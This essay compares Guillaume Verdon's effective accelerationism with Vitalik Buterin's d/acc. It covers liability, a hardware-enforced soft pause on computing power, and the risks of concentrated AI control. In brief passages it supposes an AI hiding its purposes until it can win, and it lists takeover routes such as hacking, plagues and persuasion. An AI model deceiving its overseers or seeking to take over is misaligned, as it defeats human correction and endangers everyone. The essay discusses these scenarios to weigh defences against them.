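E/acc's best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". He is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and founded the AI company Extropic. According to Bankless's summary in episode 209 (February 2024), he thinks AI doomers are wrong and are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

Verdon's case for growth draws on thermodynamics. Living things persist by capturing energy and using it to maintain and copy themselves, and those that capture more tend to spread. He sees civilization as a continuation of this process, in which successful life uses more energy and produces more intelligence. The Bankless hosts brought up whether growth makes people happy, what happens to the poorest, and the fact that cancer also grows. The cancer objection is serious because a tumour captures energy well, yet nobody thinks it should win. If AI turned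 out to use energy better than people do, the physics would give no reason to prefer people.

His stronger argument is that nobody can predict which technologies will turn out well, so it is safer for many independent groups to try different things than for a regulator to commit everyone to one plan that might be wrong. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, the physicist Steve Hsu discussed with him doomers, the centralization of power, and "hyperstition", the idea that a story about the future can help make it come true. On this view, fear of AI could push governments into building what they feared. That may be so, but confident stories can also do harm, for example by persuading engineers that they needn't test for a danger.

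Verdon did give some ground in a debate with Connor Leahy at about the same time. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer whose practical views were closer to e/acc, he avoided fairly direct questions for a while and then agreed that some technologies might need banning. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* found him different enough from his online persona to need a separate name, such as "the Good Jezos". Someone who would ban even one technology has accepted that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, so the remaining disagreement is about whether AI is dangerous enough to ban.

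Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026 on a podcast run by the crypto arm of Andreessen's firm. One of the two other participants, Eddy Lazzarin, is that arm's chief technology officer and has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", so Buterin was debating on a podcast aligned with the other side. In the published outline of the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, thermodynamics and entropy take up about 21 minutes, open source and AI that runs on people's own machines about 18, and whether to slow AI down about eight.

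The organisers' list of topics describes the biggest risks of AI as ranging "from surveillance to concentration of power" and does not mention extinction. In April, a16z re-released the debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men distrust a world in which a few people own the most powerful AI, so control is a natural point of agreement. Buterin had already granted the accelerationists a lot in his essay, including the huge benefits of technology and the poor record of its critics. But the organisers' summaries record no concession by either man on whether anyone can steer technological acceleration at all.

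If nobody can choose the direction of technology, d/acc is futile, because a country or company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. The ban on CFCs shows that rivals can sometimes agree to stop, but it was an easier case because manufacturers could offer substitutes that did the same job, and a more capable AI has no obvious substitute. Nielsen wrote that people have already given up much of their agency to a superhuman entity, meaning the system of rivalry itself, when they say they must build superhuman AI because otherwise China will.

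### When the first failure is fatal

Yudkowsky and others who expect doom have an objection that applies to both Buterin and Verdon. A record of fixing problems afterwards is reassuring only if people survive the next problem. London could clean its air because most Londoners survived the smog. If the first superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody will be left to build the next version.

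Trial and error by many independent groups works when each failure stays local, but it is dangerous when one failure can reach everyone. If twenty laboratories each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 1% chance of killing all of humanity, the chance that at least one does so is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). The variety Verdon favors protects people against one bad plan, but in this case it increases the risk.

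The usual reply is that weaker AIs will misbehave first and do limited damage, so people will get several tries before a failure could be catastrophic. This is plausible if progress is gradual. It is less convincing if an AI hides its purposes until it can win, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, because people then couldn't infer much about its later behaviour from its good record in tests. Engineers face a similar problem with defences. They can test an air filter against real viruses, but they can't test any defence against a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

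Buterin moved towards this objection in January 2025. Bitcoinist, a crypto news site, quoted him as writing that "it's not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive", when he thought superintelligence could be as little as five years away. To avoid destruction or an irreversible trap, he wrote, "we can't just accelerate the good". It would also be necessary to slow down the bad, and he proposed a soft pause on computing power as one way to do it.

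## Against concentrated control: Buterin's alternatives for superintelligence

A soft pause requires somebody with the power to impose it. This made it an awkward proposal for Buterin, because much of his 2023 essay warned against trying to save the world by giving a few people enormous power over AI and hoping they use it well.

### One AI for the world

One such plan was the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Governments would set up a joint laboratory to build the most advanced AI and stop everybody else from trying. Buterin thought that if the laboratory built a superintelligence, it would naturally turn into a minimal world government.

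The "pivotal act" is an attempt to avoid a permanent ruler. Some group builds a superintelligence that does one thing to make the world easier to defend, then stops and disappears. The example Buterin gave 80,000 Hours was an AI that completes all of d/acc's defensive projects and burns every chip farm, giving people a couple more decades to solve the rest. Supporters hope that building an AI they can trust with one job, and agreeing on that job, will be easier than building one fit to govern.

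Buterin acknowledged that a single developer, with no rivals to outrun, could stop and test, and that there would be only one system to shut off if something went wrong. Wiblin added that countries might put off handing their armies to AI if they weren't afraid of falling behind. But an AI that can burn every chip farm can do a great deal else, and whoever chooses its one job briefly rules the world. The plan also assumes that its builders have already solved most of the problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do as they ask.

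### Why tyranny might become permanent

Even a brutal empire used to have places where its officials rarely looked, as in the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Buterin thinks AI could remove that limit. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that similar tools would let 500 officials, or even five, control a whole country. He told 80,000 Hours that Russia already lets some protests go ahead, identifies the participants from camera footage, and arrests them days or months later.

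A dictator also needs people to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. Buterin credited such refusals with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. He wrote that a dictator with a robot army could get drunk at 10 p.m., get angry about something on Twitter at 11, and have an invasion under way by midnight.

He therefore worried about lock-in, a regime that nobody can ever remove. Past tyrannies have ended when a foreign power defeated them, when their soldiers changed sides, or when the ruler died and the successors quarrelled. A world government with loyal machines would have no foreign enemies and no soldiers who could change sides. A consortium of governments might not become a tyranny, and one in which many members hold a veto would be harder to seize than a national laboratory. But even a small chance of tyranny matters if it would be permanent. Someone who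 thinks extinction is as likely as not may accept that chance, but at Buterin's estimate of one in ten, the consortium would have to be much less likely to become a tyranny to be worth the risk.

Wiblin suspected that many arguments about AI are about how far people trust authority. He had grown up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government. Buterin reminded him, "I am from Mother Russia," and added that distrust of authority extends well beyond libertarians. People might accept their own government as ruler of the world, but far fewer would accept one chosen at random from the major powers.

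### The nine polls

As evidence that others share this fear, he cited nine small polls in which his followers chose between a ten-year delay and a monopoly held by a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, and in seven the margin was at least two to one.

That is unlikely to be a fluke. If each poll had been a coin toss, delay would have won all nine only once in 512 attempts. But some people may have answered several of the polls, and repeating the question doesn't make Buterin's followers more representative of the public. The polls are decent evidence that his audience dislikes AI monopolies, whoever holds them.

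Delay was the winning answer, so the polls aren't evidence against a pause, but they aren't much evidence for one because nobody could vote to let companies carry on as before. Buterin thought the polls helped explain the resistance to licensing schemes, which restrict AI to fewer developers. He wondered whether people might prefer to ban extremely advanced AI research and require developers to open-source whatever remained legal. That policy would be stricter than most of those he was criticising.

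### Many AIs

Supporters of polytheistic AI want to avoid the danger of a single dominant AI by having countries, companies and perhaps individuals own powerful AIs, with none much stronger than the rest. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that any political theory based on human history would favour this over building one big god, but he doubts that such a balance would last.

Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another. If both double in capability every year, the leader is still 10% ahead after a decade. But an AI that helps to design its successor may improve faster the more capable it gets. A simple equation for this is

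dx/dt = x²

where *x* is capability and *t* is time in years. Starting from 1.1 and 1, the two AIs reach about 2.4 and 2 after six months. After 0.9 years they are at 110 and 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery in nanotechnology, that lets whoever finds it first take everything.

The equation is only an illustration. AI also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, and competitors can copy one another's ideas. If these things keep growth close to a steady doubling, a balance among AIs could last much longer than Buterin fears.

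His experience with Ethereum gave him another reason for doubt. The computers that maintain Ethereum can run any of several independently written programs, and the community tries to keep each program below half of the network so that one bug can't affect most of it. A program called Prysm once had more than 70%, and its share fell to under 45% only because people deliberately reduced it. Many ordinary markets also tend towards monopoly, and Buterin thought superintelligent AIs acting on their own would be even harder to balance, because nobody would be strong enough to correct them. The people who gave up Prysm also lost very little by switching to another program, whereas an army that gave up the best AI would lose a lot.

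### Merging with AI

Even if the AIs stayed in balance, humans might not matter much. When Buterin asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would like to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs called Minds look after comfortable, long-lived humans. Buterin thought the Minds were completely in charge and the humans were little more than pets. He didn't expect the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where the computers obey the crew, to last. He compared the computers' position to that of an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a release.

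Buterin's answer in 2023 was for people to become part of the superintelligence. They would start with tools that a person steers closely, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, which could take him 20 rounds of corrections to produce a specific picture. Later, brain-computer interfaces would cut the delay between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might upload their minds to computers, which would also let them keep backups. Since humans would take part in every important decision, the AI would have less opportunity to pursue its own plans. Buterin wants open-source developers to lead this work because he doesn't want a large company's secret software reading people's minds.

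Wiblin suspected that merging was a vain hope, and Buterin's own assumptions support him. Buterin expects a superintelligence to think a thousand times faster than people, so in the ten seconds a person takes to consider a decision, it would have the equivalent of nearly three hours. An implant could deliver the question sooner, but the person's neurons would be as slow as ever. A company that left the person out would get its answers faster, and Buterin made the same point about competition when he dismissed *Star Trek*. Uploading might solve this, but it comes at the end of his plan.

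Brain implants also take longer to develop than software. A software company can test a new version on a million users in a week, while an implant maker has to recruit patients, operate on them and wait. Buterin's January 2025 essay *d/acc* added intermediate steps such as virtual reality and sensors that read electrical signals from muscles. These avoid surgery but leave the user's thinking as slow as before. He gives some probability to superintelligence arriving in five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred. Merging could plausibly be ready in fifty years. If superintelligence arrives in five, he argued, merging at least gives people an answer when asked what they are buying time for.

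### Liability

The 2023 essay had no real plan for buying time. In *d/acc*, Buterin said the most compelling criticism he had received came from the AI safety community. He summarized it as the argument that people "can't just accelerate the good." These critics thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He therefore asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years off.

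Buterin began by criticizing SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He disagreed with the common complaint that it threatened open source, because it covered only the most powerful models. But he thought technology was already making the cost threshold outdated. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million, and in some new models, costs were moving from training to answering queries. He also thought militaries were the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their own from regulation.

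Buterin's preferred policy was liability, which lets people sue for the damage an AI causes, regardless of how engineers built it. He wanted to start with users, since they decide what the AI does. Liable users would want AI that follows their instructions closely, which would give developers a reason to supply it. Because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold developers liable, along with deployers, who offer AI as a service.

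His most original suggestion was to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers. The hacking wave of autumn 2026 supports this idea, because ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Britain's cyber agency had seen by that November. Courts would still need to consider whether the owner had taken reasonable care, to avoid punishing victims for bad luck.

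Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If the AI kills everyone, no one will be left to bring a lawsuit. Buterin also conceded that liability wouldn't apply to armed forces.

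### How the soft pause would work

Buterin would turn to the soft pause if someone convinced him that liability was too weak. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, but use it only at a critical moment. He thought a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

In the version he described in *d/acc*, manufacturers would put a secure chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware. To keep running, the hardware would need weekly digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centre and leave their own on. Consumer laptops wouldn't need the chip, and Buterin expected the nuisance of getting a weekly signature online to discourage anyone from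 extending the scheme to them.

The design is an ingenious answer to the fear of monopoly because it lets these bodies stop AI without giving them any AI. But any one of the three could shut down every new AI data centre in the world. If each has an independent 2% chance in a given year of wrongly withholding its signature, through error or blackmail, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 6% (1 − 0.98³). Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to about 0.1%, but two bodies would then have to withhold their signatures to stop AI in a real emergency. If each has an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger in time, Buterin's rule stops the machines 87.5% of the time and the two-signature rule only 50%. He was right to choose the stricter rule if a missed emergency could be fatal, but governments may find it hard to accept.

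The chips would also take time to spread, because existing machines don't have them. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year and all new hardware included the chip, machines with the chip would provide 90% of that power after about two years and 99% after about four. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have to agree on the scheme almost immediately.

Once the pause began, better algorithms would wear it away. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need only a sixth of the computing power to get the same result. The time needed to cancel out a cut is

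years = ln(1 ÷ share of computing power left) ÷ ln 6

This gives about 1.3 years for a 90% cut and 2.6 years for a 99% cut. After two years of a 90% cut, developers would have 3.6 times as much effective computing power as when the pause began, compared with 36% as much under a 99% cut. Of the two ends of Buterin's range, only the 99% cut could therefore hold AI back for the full two years.

That calculation assumes that research continues at its old speed, but it would probably slow down because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the cut slowed algorithmic progress to twofold a year, developers would need 3.3 years to make up for a 90% cut and 6.6 years for a 99% one. A sudden cut would also shut down most of the AI then running. Buterin thought this could decide whether people won a fast-moving fight with a runaway AI.

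He called both liability and the pause stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed sixfold each year, they alone would reduce it by a factor of about 7,800 in five years, so his guess is reasonable for all but the largest machines.

Some American politicians want to act sooner. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and by March 2026 Doom Debates was discussing it as a joint proposal with Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A moratorium is much simpler than the soft pause and doesn't need a new kind of chip or a treaty. But it would leave existing data centres running at full power in an emergency, and companies could build elsewhere. The soft pause would let construction continue everywhere until the danger appeared. Buterin has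 said any limits should apply to everyone equally. He objected to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits.

### Defence against a smarter opponent

Buterin discussed d/acc in 2025 with Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, who had been talking about it since December 2023, within weeks of Buterin's essay. In another interview, which Doom Debates republished, Shapira put the chance of doom at 50% and said he didn't see how people would survive building a superintelligence. He also rejected the idea that people must wait for an experiment before worrying. Engineers could test the James Webb Space Telescope only on Earth, but they reasoned well enough about space for it to work there the first time.

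For someone with Shapira's view, d/acc is weakest against superintelligence, the threat that matters most. Buterin listed three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. He matched each with one of his defensive domains. But a far smarter opponent might find a way that no human would think of, and it would need only one. Even if the list were complete and each defence had an independent 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 73% chance that all three held.

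Some defences work however clever the attacker is. In *d/acc*, Buterin gave formal verification as an example of work that could reduce vulnerability to cyberattacks, possibly including those of a superintelligent AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. An attacker can't defeat a correct proof, but it can target whatever the proof leaves out, such as faulty hardware or an employee with a password. Similarly, an air filter removes a virus regardless of who designed it, but the designer could choose a disease that spreads through water. Nobody has a comparable defence against persuasion. These defences should therefore help a good deal against an AI somewhat smarter than people and much less against one vastly smarter. Buterin proposes using them alongside the pause, which would weaken the AI or delay its arrival.

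The safety side can reply that the pause undermines Buterin's case against central power, because somebody would have to inspect chip factories, catch smugglers and deal with any country that refused to join. Buterin made much the same objection himself in 2024, in reply to Wiblin. Wiblin had complained that, as he remembered it, one of the Bankless hosts called effective altruism anti-technology when Buterin was on the show, and he thought the two camps were much closer than that. Buterin argued that their disagreement was deep, because a pause would probably need something like a global government. Anyone who got just short of a deadly superintelligence could make trillions of dollars, so the body stopping them would have to be very powerful. Other people would then try to use it to ban things he favours, such as genetic engineering to make humans more intelligent.

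The soft pause reduces this danger by leaving personal computers alone. It also doesn't have to reach every small country, because it aims to stop only 90 to 99% of computing power. Buterin thought random inspections could verify it, and that a technical shutdown would make military exemptions harder to arrange than a legal shutdown would. He has accepted some central power to avoid much more later. That is sensible at a p(doom) of one in ten, but he can no longer object to a safety plan merely because it needs international enforcement.

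Some people on the safety side will fund both kinds of work. In April 2026 Doom Debates advertised $20 million to $40 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had commented on a draft of Buterin's 2023 essay. Tallinn's priorities included global off switches and automatic shutdown controls in hardware. The fund had a separate track for projects that prevent concentrations of authority, and Shapira recommended that track to listeners who had heard Buterin's episode.
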